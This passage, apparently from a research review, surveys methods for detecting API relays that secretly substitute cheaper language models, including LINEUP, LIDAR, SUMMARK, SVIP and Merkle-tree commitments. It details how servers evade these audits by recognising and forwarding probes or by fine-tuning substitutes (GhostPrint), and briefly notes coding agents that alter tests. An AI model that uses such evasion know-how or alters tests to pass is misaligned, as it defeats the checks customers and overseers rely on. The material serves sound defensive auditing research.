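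Answers about obscure facts were more stable. Tian built a reduced version of KBF, the test that uses facts near the edge of a model's knowledge. With KBF's own rule for how much disagreement to allow, the reduced version flagged 3% of honest long sessions and 97% of substitutes after a handoff. But these figures come from only two claimed models, Gemma and Qwen3-32B. A third, OLMo-3.1-32B, produced only six facts stable enough to use.

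Random-number probes also work in long conversations if the auditor compares the answers with those the official model gives after similar conversation histories. Used this way, the probes detected 89% to 100% of substitute models. The relay could still recognise a probe and forward it to the claimed model.

### LINEUP compares replies to the same history

Tian's own test, LINEUP, sends no probes through the relay. Suppose a customer has received the relay's reply to turn five. The auditor sends the same history and the same user message to the official claimed model m times, usually four. A classifier then scores how much each reply resembles the claimed model's writing, and the auditor finds where the relay's reply ranks among the official ones:

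$$u = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(\#\{\text{official scores below the relay's}\} + V\,\big(\#\{\text{official scores equal to it}\} + 1\big)\Big)$$

V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four official replies and no ties, u falls between 0 and 0.2 if the relay's reply has the lowest score of the five, between 0.2 and 0.4 if it has the second lowest, and so on. The rank-based uniformity test uses a similar formula but needs a local copy of the model, while LINEUP needs only the official API.

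If the relay forwarded the request to the claimed model, its reply and the four official replies are five samples from the same distribution. The relay's reply is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth, a property called exchangeability. This makes u equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an auditor who flags values below 0.05 will wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. That rate is the same for any scoring method, so a poor classifier makes the test miss substitutes but doesn't cause extra false alarms. Drift doesn't cause them either, because the official replies are generated from the same conversation history.

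A single turn is weak evidence. With four official replies, even a substitute whose reply always has the lowest score gets u = V/5, which is below 0.05 only when V is below 0.25. One turn can therefore detect at most 25% of substitutes at the 5% level. With m official replies, the limit is (m + 1) times the false-positive rate, so the auditor would need 19 official replies before a single turn could detect every substitute.

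LINEUP gets around this limit by combining k turns with Fisher's method:

$$F = -2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t$$

In an honest session, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For four turns, the 5% threshold is 15.5. Suppose the four values of u are 0.10, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.20. None would raise a flag alone, but together they give an F of 16.7, so the auditor flags the session. A substitute whose reply ranked lowest in all four turns would fail the check about 96% of the time.

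### How well LINEUP works

In the preregistered trial with Sonnet and Sol as the claimed models, LINEUP flagged 5.6% of 160 sessions that used the claimed model. It detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute after four audited turns. The detection rate varied widely between pairs of claimed and substitute models. It was 97% when Luna or DeepSeek replaced Sol, 62% when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet, and 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol.

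The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. The auditor pays the official price four times for each turn she checks, so most customers would check only a sample of their sessions. Using fewer official replies would save money but make the test much weaker. With one reply per turn instead of four, it detected only 29% of the substitutes.

A plain threshold on the classifier's score did almost as well in this trial, detecting 77% of the substitutes. But that threshold was based on honest sessions that Tian had recorded at the same time with the same settings, which an auditor rarely has. LINEUP had a larger advantage with the simpler word-counting classifier, detecting 75% of substitutes against 55%. Tian had predicted that LINEUP would do better when the substitute was Haiku in place of Sonnet, but the observed difference, 78% against 70%, was too small to confirm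 that.

A variant called LINEUP-MMD compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) instead of ranking a single score. It detected every substitute session after four turns and 86% after two, while flagging about 5% of honest sessions. These results are promising, but Tian added this analysis after seeing the main results. LINEUP-MMD also needs at least two turns to flag anything at the 5% level.

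Mixed routing weakens LINEUP, as it does other tests. Tian tested this with open-weight models, using eight official replies per turn and eight audited turns. LINEUP detected every session in which the substitute answered all eight turns, about 78% of sessions in which it answered half, and about 35% in which it answered a quarter. A relay that replaced one turn in ten would probably pass most audits of this length.

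A relay that knows the scoring method can also have the substitute write several replies and return the one that looks most like the claimed model. In trials with open-weight models, choosing the best of eight replies lowered LINEUP's detection rate from 90% to 78%. This multiplies the relay's output costs by eight, but at list prices eight Haiku replies would still cost 40% as much as one Sonnet reply of the same length. The trick fails if the auditor uses a different kind of score, such as LINEUP-MMD, which still detected the substitute in every session. An auditor should therefore keep her scoring method secret.

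### When an auditor can use LINEUP

LINEUP requires access to the official model. People who use shadow APIs because the developer does not serve their region may lack that access, and they are among the customers most exposed to substitution. The test also cannot detect a substitution by the developer, since the official replies might come from the same substitute.

The auditor has to match the relay's settings, including sampling parameters and reasoning effort. If an honest relay's settings differ from the auditor's, its reply and the official replies come from different distributions, and the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds. In practice, LINEUP with the neural classifier rarely flagged small changes such as a different temperature.

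The official replies also have to be recent, because a provider may update the model between the relay's reply and the audit. In an earlier trial, Tian collected them two to four days late, and LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Tian blames the delay, but a true false-positive rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 sessions about 12% of the time. That trial also used a different reasoning setting. It is therefore unclear how quickly official replies go out of date, and collecting them within minutes is safest.

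An auditor should decide in advance how many turns to check. Tian tried an anytime-valid version that lets the auditor look at the result after every turn. With four official replies per turn, it detected only 9% of substitutes after four turns, compared with 82% for Fisher's method. Longer audits help more. In 16-turn conversations between open-weight models, LINEUP detected 87% of substitutes after four audited turns and all of them after eight.

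### From chat to coding agents

Tian's main experiments use chat, although coding agents are the most common use of relays. In a small pilot, Tian added a 2,000-token system prompt containing agent instructions and five tool definitions. LINEUP flagged 3% to 6% of honest sessions and detected 81% to 93% of substitutes after four turns. But the software never ran any tools, and only 1% of the replies tried to call one. The pilot shows that LINEUP can work with a long system prompt, but it didn't test an agent that edits files and reads error messages for an hour.

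A real agent often returns only a tool call, which leaves little text for a text classifier to work with. *AgentProv* checks the model by its tool calls instead. In one of its 20 tasks, the model has to schedule a team meeting and can choose among four tools with equivalent descriptions: `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` and `book_calendar_event`. The auditor repeats each task 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares the choices with those of the claimed model. The 1,000 requests cost less than a dollar in total.

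The test in *AgentProv* distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open-weight models and never flagged a model compared with itself. It also matched nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter to the same models on OpenAI's API. Because a system prompt rarely changes which tool a model picks, only one of 15 trials with an added prompt caused a false alarm. Instructions from an agent framework caused false alarms more often, for two of six genuine models.

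Mixed routing is a bigger weakness. When GPT-4o-mini answered some of the requests meant for GPT-4o, *AgentProv* detected the substitution if GPT-4o answered 40% of them or fewer, but not if it answered half. With GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, the endpoint passed once the real model answered 40%. The test's requests are also separate and short, so the results do not show whether a model's choice of tools drifts after many earlier calls.

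Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tested models on complete coding tasks. A harness is the program that gives a model its instructions, runs the tools it asks for and returns the results. Their method, LIDAR, has three small tasks, each in two versions:

- In the first task, the agent fixes a bug, and only one version tells it to run the tests afterwards. The researchers record whether and how it checks its work.
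- In the second, one version makes the first test run fail with a temporary error. Some models retry at once, while others look for a cause.
- In the third, one version includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions. The researchers record which one the agent follows and whether it alters the test.

LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as how often the agent reads a file before editing it, and compares them with 15 earlier samples from each known model. A human reader can sometimes see the differences too. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and finished, Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again before finishing, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests.

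With 24 models and three harnesses, LIDAR identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time. In those trials, the auditor had samples from every model that might be answering. When Wang and colleagues included unfamiliar models, LIDAR identified 71% to 76% of the samples from known models and mistook 12% to 15% of the samples from unfamiliar models for those of a known model. An audit of an honest provider would therefore fail to confirm the claimed model roughly a quarter of the time. The auditor also needs a separate set of samples for each harness.

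LIDAR cannot yet detect a handoff between models mid-session, because all six runs start in fresh sessions and the method assumes that one model does all the work. A substitute may also pick up habits from the model it replaces. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that in shopping and travel-planning tasks, agents that inherited another model's history shifted their reasoning behaviour toward that model's. If the same happens in coding, a substitute that took over from a careful model might run tests more often, and LIDAR's samples from fresh sessions would no longer describe it well.

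LINEUP's approach could in principle work for long agent sessions. An auditor could send an agent's exact history to the official model and compare the next step it proposes with the one the relay returned, without carrying out either. The auditor would need a score designed for tool calls, and sending a long history four extra times for every audited step would be expensive.

### Marking the reasoning summary

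Some APIs return a short summary of the model's hidden reasoning along with the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts a watermark in this summary, a statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can detect. The method, SUMMARK, gives each model its own secret set of tokens (words and word pieces), covering about 30% of the vocabulary. A small add-on to the model's weights makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries.

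To check a summary, the auditor counts the tokens from the claimed model's set and calculates

$$Z = \frac{C - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. A score far below the usual range suggests that the summary came from another model.

Zhang and colleagues tested SUMMARK on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, it detected an average of 97.5% of substitutes on general questions and more than 99.9% on mathematics and programming. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection on mathematics to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A provider could also train a substitute to imitate the watermark from examples, and in the worst case the auditor accepted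 63% of those forgeries.

The provider has to use SUMMARK's add-on whenever it serves the claimed model, so SUMMARK is better suited to audits that a provider has agreed to than to catching an anonymous reseller. The watermark also covers only the summary, so a provider could still pass the audit by having the claimed model write the summary while a cheaper model writes the answer.

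## How can a dishonest server pass the challenges?

Most of the detection rates so far apply to servers that treat probes like any other request. A dishonest server can evade detection by selective forwarding, sending suspected probes to the claimed model while a substitute answers ordinary requests. It can also train the substitute to answer probes the way the claimed model does.

### Chess by post

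Forwarding a challenge is an old trick. In a puzzle that mathematicians usually credit to John Conway, a novice plays two chess grandmasters by post, as white against one and black against the other. She copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are playing each other. She will draw both games or win one and lose the other, and anyone who judges her by her moves will think she is a superb player.

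The relay attack on bank cards described earlier works the same way. The cryptographer Yvo Desmedt drew attention to it in the late 1980s and called it "mafia fraud". For example, a card reader in a restaurant run by criminals can relay the signals from a customer's card to an accomplice in a jewellery shop, who uses them to buy diamonds.

In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed a defence called distance bounding. The verifier sends the card one random bit at a time and measures how long each answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a microsecond comes from at most 150 metres away. If the genuine card is too far away to answer in time, the criminals have to guess, and they would get 20 bits right only about once in a million attempts.

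A time limit helps much less with language models than with cards. A card answers a one-bit challenge almost instantly, but a model can take ten seconds to write a reply. Sending the request to the far side of the world and back adds about 0.2 seconds, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in a busy server's response time. The detour would be easier to notice with a one-word reply, which takes less time to generate. But forwarding requests is the service an honest relay sells, so the delay is not evidence of fraud.

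Even a perfectly enforced deadline would not show who did the work. In *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026) study verifiable delay functions, which are calculations that take many steps in strict sequence but are quick to check. On their computer, a million steps took seven seconds to compute and 12 milliseconds to check. If someone receives a fresh challenge and returns the right result faster than a given computer could, a faster computer must have done the work. But that computer could belong to someone else, and the recipient could have passed the challenge to them.

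The timing of individual tokens might be more useful. Many APIs send a reply token by token, so a customer can record when each token arrives. Small models usually generate text faster than large ones, so a reply that arrives too fast for the claimed model would be suspicious. This check would work on ordinary replies, so forwarding the probes would not defeat it. But a server can easily slow down a fast substitute by adding delays. Speed also depends on the hardware, the number of other customers and any relay along the way. Timing could catch a careless operator, but normal timing is weak evidence that the claimed model answered.

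### A short proof

If a server recognises every probe and forwards it to the claimed model, no test of the answers can expose the server.

Suppose the auditor sends k probes, each in a new conversation. She may choose them at random and may take earlier answers into account. Let Q be the probability that she chooses a particular probe, given everything so far, and let P(a|q) be the probability that the claimed model gives answer a to probe q. An honest server returns the claimed model's answer to each probe. The cheating server does the same, provided it forwards the probes with the same settings. With either server, the probability of a given list of questions and answers is

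$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} Q(q_i \mid q_1,a_1,\dots,q_{i-1},a_{i-1})\; P(a_i \mid q_i)$$

The auditor's test uses only this list and perhaps some random numbers of its own, so it flags both servers equally often. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-positive rate. For example, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest servers will catch 5% of these cheating ones.

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova prove a general result they call "identity blindness". If two parties produce transcripts with the same distribution, nobody who sees only a transcript can tell which party produced it. Identifying the party requires something besides the transcript, such as a registered key or a trusted observer.

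Sending probes at random times, or sending more of them, doesn't help against a server that recognises them by their content. Miao and colleagues point out that such a server can use a substitute model for a different share of probes than of ordinary requests. The earlier upper limit on the substitute's share, based on 200 clean checks, would then apply only to the probes, and the substitute could be answering every ordinary request.

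A relay that forwards everything would pass the same test, but it isn't cheating, because the customer gets the model they paid for. With selective forwarding, the auditor correctly concludes that the claimed model answered her probes but wrongly assumes that it also answered the other requests.

Forwarding probes is also cheap. Even for GPT-6 Astra, a KBF audit costs less than a dollar, and the server would pay about the same to forward all of it. If the server mistakes 10% of ordinary requests for probes and forwards them too, it still keeps about 90% of its savings. An auditor with the same false positive rate would accuse many honest providers.

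### How well can a server recognise probes?

The proof assumes that the server recognizes probes perfectly, which a real server is unlikely to do. Tian tested how close a simple classifier could get using counts of words and character sequences. The classifier had to distinguish 407 probes from 6,600 ordinary user messages. The probes asked about the model's identity, tested its knowledge, requested random output or asked for opinions.

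With the threshold set to misclassify 1% of ordinary messages, the classifier recognised 98% of the probes after training on all four types. It recognised fewer probes of types missing from its training data: 60% of identity questions, 46% of knowledge questions, 30% of opinion questions and 4% of requests for random output. But it could learn to recognise a type from a single example.

Hiding a probe inside a natural request also reduced recognition, from 98% to 46%. A determined server would probably recognize more probes than this, because it could use a stronger classifier and tolerate more than 1% false positives.

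KBF-style questions, which ask about facts near the edge of a model's knowledge, were the hardest to recognise. The classifier found none of them when it had seen no examples and 40% after one example. If the auditor also hid them in a natural request, it found 18%. Fang and colleagues, who developed KBF, assume that a relay operator may know their method and any public question sets. They don't claim it is secure against an operator who recognises every probe.

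A dishonest server may recognize a challenge question by its form, even if the question is secret and chosen separately for each session. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that simple rules picked out 38% to 60% of such questions because they were short and factual. That study examined a different threat, malicious instructions planted in a model's input.

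In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much selective forwarding helps a cheating server. They replaced three claimed models with smaller ones from the same families, and trained a small neural network to recognise past audit questions and send any matches to the claimed model. Against LLMmap, which uses a small fixed set of questions, forwarding raised the share of audits the server passed from 12% to 35% for Gemma, from 4% to 70% for Qwen2 and from 6% to 70% for Phi-3.

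Forwarding helped the server much less against audits that use everyday chat prompts. It had no effect on a test that classifies a model by its writing, and it raised the pass rate on Model Equality Testing by about 7 points for each model. A better recogniser might find more of these prompts, but customers send similar ones, so the server would also have to forward many ordinary requests.

### What the missed probes are worth

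Suppose a server uses a substitute for all ordinary requests but recognises a share r of the probes and sends those to the claimed model. The substitute answers the remaining 1 − r, so the probes look to the auditor like mixed routing. The table uses two examples from earlier. In one, a probe answered by the substitute exposes it half the time. In the other, the claimed model answers "heads" 90% of the time and the substitute 50%, and the auditor flags the server when the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1.

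| Share of probes recognised | Probes needed for a 95% chance of exposure | Average number of coin flips before a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 14 |
| 40% | 9 | 33 |
| 46% | 10 | 39 |
| 98% | 299 | about 20,000 |
| 100% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Hiding probes in natural requests is therefore worth the effort. If it reduces the share of probes that are recognized from 98% to 46%, as in Tian's experiment, the auditor needs 10 probes instead of 299.

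The same calculation applies to KBF. Fang and colleagues developed a version for mixed routing that sends each batch of questions twice and compares both sets of answers with recent ones from the official model. In simulations, it detected 95% of servers that used a substitute for as little as 15% of requests. If a server recognises 40% of the questions, one that uses the substitute for every ordinary request would appear to use it for 60%, which this version should still detect. But a server that uses it for 20% of ordinary requests would appear to use it for only 12%, below the 15% at which the method reached 95% detection. Fang and colleagues warn that their estimates of the share may not represent ordinary traffic if the server recognises audits.

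These numbers assume that the server judges each probe separately. It could instead forward everything from an account once it has recognised one probe. The auditor then has to expose the substitute before the server first recognises a probe. If each missed probe exposes the substitute with probability d, her chance of success is at most

$$\frac{(1-r)d}{r+(1-r)d}$$

With d = 50%, the customer's chance of catching the server is at most 43% if it recognises 40% of probes, and 1% if it recognises 98%. Sending more probes from the same account cannot raise this limit, so she would have to open new accounts to improve her chance. However, once her account is flagged, she gets the claimed model for all her requests. Sending an obvious probe at the start of every session could therefore protect her, as long as the server keeps reacting this way.

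### A substitute that is almost the claimed model

A server can pass without recognising the probes if its substitute model answers them well enough. The simplest substitute is a quantised copy of the claimed model. Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers could not distinguish such copies from the originals. In earlier research they cite, the same kind of classifier distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series about 80% of the time.

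A server can make a quantised copy even harder to detect by using it for only some of the replies. Cai and colleagues prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama models with 25 short Wikipedia passages in several languages and collected replies of up to 50 tokens. When 8-bit copies generated every reply, Model Equality Testing could distinguish them from the original models fairly well. When the copies generated only 20% of the replies, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-positive rate.

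Some audits can still detect mixing. API-TAIL usually caught a substitute model with a 10% share, although it tested for different models rather than quantised copies. Mixing works best when the two models are already hard to tell apart.

A provider can also make a poor result hard to interpret. Raising the temperature can lower a model's benchmark scores, so a provider that doesn't disclose the temperature can blame a low score on its settings. If the auditor relies on a published benchmark, the server can also recognise the questions and forward them.

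Log probabilities reveal smaller changes to the weights than the generated text does. Cai and colleagues called them the strongest software evidence available, but found that they also varied with the serving program and type of processor when the weights stayed the same. A provider can also stop returning them, or return genuine ones only for requests it suspects are probes. Several major providers removed or restricted one API feature after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities.

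Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic in the later conference version of the study. Its abstract describes software-only methods as "fundamentally unreliable" and says that random variation in production systems defeats log-probability tests. That claim seems too sweeping when the provider isn't trying to evade the audit. The log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues, for example, could often detect very small changes to the weights. But it sends the same one-letter prompt every time, so a dishonest server could easily recognise it.

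### Training a substitute to pass

Zhang and colleagues also tested a more active kind of imitation, which they call GhostPrint. It fine-tunes a small model to imitate the claimed model's answers to the type of question used in an audit, while leaving most of the small model's other behaviour unchanged. They assume the server knows how the audit works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

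A mathematical analysis shows that there are limits to how well a substitute model can imitate the claimed one. It treats one layer of a model as a matrix, a table of numbers that transforms an input into an output. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can add only a correction of some low rank r to the substitute's matrix. If the ranks of the two models' matrices differ by more than r, no such correction can remove the whole difference between them, and some inputs will always produce different outputs.

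An audit uses only a small sample of possible inputs, however. For the best correction, the average squared error on the audit's questions is at most

$$\|R\|^2 \sum_{i>r} \lambda_i$$

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the difference, and λᵢ measures how much the questions vary in the i-th direction, starting with the largest. If the questions vary in r or fewer directions, the sum is zero and the substitute can match the claimed model on every question. A third result is that if the program that judges the answers examines no more than r directions of the output, a correction exists that hides every difference the program could detect.

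These results favour audits that ask varied questions and judge the answers on many features. But the theorems apply to a single layer, whereas a language model has many layers with more complicated steps between them. The theorems also prove only that a suitable correction exists, and training may not find it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether imitation works on a whole model.

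The table shows how often each audit accepted the substitute as the claimed model, before and after GhostPrint. The figure in brackets is how often it accepted the real claimed model.

| Substitute and claimed model | LLMmap | Text classifier | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B for 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B for 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) |
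| Phi-3 mini for medium | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

After training, the substitutes passed LLMmap almost as often as the real models, and the small Gemma passed slightly more often. This fits the theory, since LLMmap's questions are few and similar. The evidence that training helps substitutes pass Model Equality Testing is much weaker. The percentages for this test are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests only 30 trials each, so gains of 7 to 17 points could be due to chance. Even before training, the test accepted two of the three substitutes at least a third of the time.

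Imitating a model from a different family was harder in some audits. LLMmap accepted a small Gemma imitating the larger Qwen2 0% of the time, and a small Qwen2 imitating the larger Gemma 6% of the time. The text classifier accepted both more than 95% of the time, perhaps partly because it chose between only two models, while LLMmap chose among 52.

GhostPrint copies the claimed model's manner but not its ability. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the small Gemma scored 9% after training, while the real 7-billion-parameter model scored 50%. The scores were 56% and 73% for Qwen2, and 78% and 86% for Phi-3. A test of ability would therefore easily expose the Gemma substitute, unless the server recognised the questions and forwarded them to the real model. A server could do this for well-known exam questions and use imitation for everyday prompts.

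All the models in these experiments were old and small, with at most 14 billion parameters. It is unclear whether a cheap model could imitate a current flagship equally well. The gap in ability may be larger, and a server without access to the flagship's weights would have to train the cheap model on the flagship's answers.

Auditors might respond by using several tests, so Zhang and colleagues trained each substitute to pass all three tests. The substitutes passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the model family, and the text classifier 51% to 58% of the time. But when the researchers left LLMmap out of the training, the substitutes passed it only 20%, 20% and 0% of the time.

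The researchers suggest that training a substitute model to pass some audits can also help it pass others. They cite Qwen2 and Phi-3, which passed Model Equality Testing 23% and 43% of the time after training only for the other two audits. However, these models had passed 33% and 43% of the time before any training, so the figures show no benefit.

### Auditing the turns that matter

The best defense against selective forwarding is to test ordinary replies. If the auditor waits until a reply has arrived before deciding whether to check it, the server must choose a model without knowing which turns she will test. Forwarding then works only if the server forwards nearly every turn, in which case the customer is getting the claimed model. LINEUP, which compares a relay's reply with official replies to the same history, works this way. When Tian ran the probe classifier on 320 ordinary user turns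 from LINEUP audits, it flagged none of them.

The proof no longer applies, because the audited turns are now a random sample of the turns the customer cares about. The upper limit from clean checks therefore covers ordinary requests again, but it will be looser than in the earlier example because no current test reliably detects a substitute model from a single reply.

A server could still use the substitute only for requests where the two models give similar answers, such as short acknowledgements or simple edits. The replies would pass, and the customer might notice no loss in quality, but she would pay full price for cheaper work. If the developer itself may be substituting models, the auditor can't use its official replies as a reference, and the developer could also notice that someone had sent the same conversation several times. The auditor also learns about the substitution only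 after the customer has received the reply.

### Should an auditor keep her test secret?

Tian advises keeping the scoring method private, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an audit must publish its method for others to trust it. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

The right choice depends on how the auditor wants to use the result. A customer deciding whether to leave a relay only has to convince herself, so a private test is fine. A researcher who publicly accuses a company needs a test that others can repeat. She could keep the details secret during the audit and publish them afterwards, but the next audit would need a different test.

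It is also unclear how much keeping the classifier secret helps the auditor. Different classifiers often respond to the same features of a model's writing, so a server may be able to evade the auditor's classifier by optimising against its own. In Tian's trials, relays that used the auditor's classifier to choose the best of four replies reduced detection from 90% to 85%, and relays that used a different classifier reduced it to 88%. The difference between 85% and 88% could be due to chance.

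### Renewing the questions

New questions defeat a server that only looks for exact copies of old ones. They help less if they resemble the old questions, because a classifier can learn to recognize a type of question from one example. They may not help at all against a substitute model trained to imitate the original. Zhang and colleagues tested GhostPrint's substitutes on questions kept out of the training data, so those substitutes had already learned to handle new questions of a familiar type.

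An auditor therefore needs new types of question as well as new wording. GhostPrint had low pass rates on LLMmap when it had not trained for that audit, which suggests that an unfamiliar audit can still catch a trained substitute. But for each new type, the auditor must collect reference answers from the claimed model and check that honest endpoints pass. The server also sees every question as soon as the auditor uses it. If it learns to forward questions of that type to the claimed model, the auditor won't notice, because the answers will look exactly like those of an honest server.

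## Can a provider be made to commit before it is challenged?

Selective forwarding works because the provider sees a probe before it has to choose a model. A protocol can instead require the provider to answer each request and publish a commitment to some evidence of how it produced the answer before it learns what the auditor will inspect. A provider that wants to pass must therefore prepare convincing evidence for every request.

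### SVIP and the model's hidden states

The evidence can come from the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of the model. In Qwen3-1.7B, each list has 2,048 numbers. Different models have different hidden states for the same text, so hidden states can reveal much more about a model than a short reply does. But only the party running the model can see them, and a dishonest provider can report false ones.

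In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check reported hidden states for open-weight models, designed for marketplaces where individuals and small companies rent out computing power. The marketplace trains one small network to condense the claimed model's hidden states for a prompt into a vector, typically of 1,024 numbers, and another to predict a label from that vector. The provider returns the vector with its reply. The customer calculates the correct label from the prompt and accepts the reply if the predicted label is close enough to it. Because the networks were trained only on the claimed model's hidden states, another model's hidden states usually give the wrong label.

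In the simplest version, the provider could also calculate the correct label and search for a vector that produced it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore made the label depend on a secret that the marketplace shares with the customer, while the provider receives only an encoded form of it. In tests with five claimed models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, this version wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of queries that the claimed model had answered and accepted less than 3% of those that a smaller model had answered.

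The marketplace has to keep changing the secret, because a provider that collects enough genuine vectors under one secret can train an adapter to convert a cheap model's hidden states into vectors that pass the check. Sun and colleagues recommend changing the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and replacing the networks after 200,000 secrets. *TOPLOC* (2025) objects that this approach makes security depend on a trusted third party.

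The provider can also cheat without an adapter. The vector describes only the prompt, and the provider calculates it separately from the reply, so it can run the claimed model once over the prompt, return a genuine vector and have a substitute model write the reply. This costs the provider little, because reading a token is much cheaper than writing one.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes an attack that takes even less compute. Liu treats SVIP as a check that the provider performs on request, after serving the reply, so a cheating provider needs the claimed model only for the replies that someone checks. In SVIP's published design, the provider sends the vector with every reply, so it would have to run the claimed model on every prompt. But both versions have the same weakness, because nothing ties the vector to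 the reply.

### Fixing the evidence with a Merkle tree

Liu's remedy is a "commit-open" protocol, in which the provider commits to its evidence first and reveals parts of it later. The commitment uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short value (32 bytes for SHA-256, a standard choice). Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows how to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

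A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one, so that the provider can later reveal a single record without sending all the others. Suppose a reply has four tokens and the provider has a record of the hidden state at each. It hashes the four records and gets 3a, 91, c7 and 5e (invented values, shortened for the example). It then hashes them in pairs and hashes the two results together:

```
           b4
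         /    \
       d2      08
      /  \    /  \
    3a   91  c7   5e
```

The provider publishes only the root, b4, with the reply. If the auditor later asks for position three, the provider sends the third record and the hashes 5e and d2. The auditor hashes the record to get c7, combines c7 with 5e to get 08, and combines d2 with 08 to get b4. This matches the published root, so the record is the original. An altered record would have a different hash and so produce a different root. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the provider sends only ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes, for each position the auditor opens.

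The root shows only that the provider has not changed its records since publishing the root. The records could have been false from the start, so the auditor also needs a way to check their accuracy.

### What the provider records

Liu does not use raw hidden states. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. Liu's SAE for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features, of which about 114 are active at a typical token. The protocol has four steps:

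1. The provider writes the reply and takes the model's hidden states at one published layer, about halfway through the model. For each position, it records the 32 strongest features and their values.
2. It hashes each record together with the model's name, a one-time number and hashes of the request and the reply. It publishes the Merkle root with the reply.
3. The auditor chooses positions at random, and the provider opens them.
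4. The auditor scores the opened features against a public library and rejects the session if the score is above a threshold.

The library has 96 prompts that trigger known mechanisms in language models, such as continuing a repeated pattern or recalling a fact. For each prompt i, it lists the claimed model's 32 strongest features, the usual value μ of each one, and its normal variation σ across number formats and software. The score is

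$$z_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j}\frac{|f_j-\mu_{ij}|}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

where f is the value in the opened record, or zero if the feature is missing. If a feature's usual value is 10 and its variation is 0.5, a recorded value of 10.4 adds 0.8 to the sum and a missing feature adds 20. The auditor averages the scores over the prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B the threshold is 1.509, the highest average in 112 honest runs.

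Recording and hashing the features added 18.5% to the computing time when the server processed one request at a time, and 2.1% when it processed 32 together. The auditor doesn't have to run the model, and each opening takes a few hundred bytes. If the score were reliable, she could check every turn of a long session by opening a position in each.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

The provider must not be able to predict which parts of the computation the auditor will choose. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) studies a protocol in which the provider commits to a whole computation and then proves randomly chosen parts of it. Deriving the choice of parts from the commitment saves a message, but it lets a cheating provider fabricate part of the computation, work out which parts the sample would include, and try again with a slightly different fabrication until the sample misses it.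 On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if a random sample would catch the fabrication 99% of the time, the provider would need about 100 attempts, which would take just over a second.

The sample must therefore depend on something the provider learns only after committing. This can be a fresh random number from the auditor or a value from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses a beacon to audit companies that fine-tune models for clients. The auditor takes the first value published after the provider seals its records.

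Lim and Yong also require that the provider register only one commitment per request. Otherwise it could register many and use one that the sample doesn't expose as false. The auditor needs a rule for refusals too, because a provider may not respond if the sample would expose it. Liu's auditor chooses positions after she receives the root, so the provider cannot predict them, but she would need the same two rules.

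### Four strategies for the provider

Liu considers four things a provider might do:

| Strategy | Who writes the reply | Source of the recorded features | Liu's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest service | Claimed model | Claimed model | Passes |
| Plain substitution | Substitute | Substitute | Rejected |
| Parallel run | Substitute | Claimed model | Passes, at about 97% of the cost of honest service |
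| Imitation | Substitute trained to imitate the features | The same trained substitute | Rejected |

To test plain substitution, Liu used a simple formula to convert each substitute's hidden states into the claimed model's format. Four substitutes for Qwen3-1.7B scored between 52 and 81, far above the threshold of 1.509.

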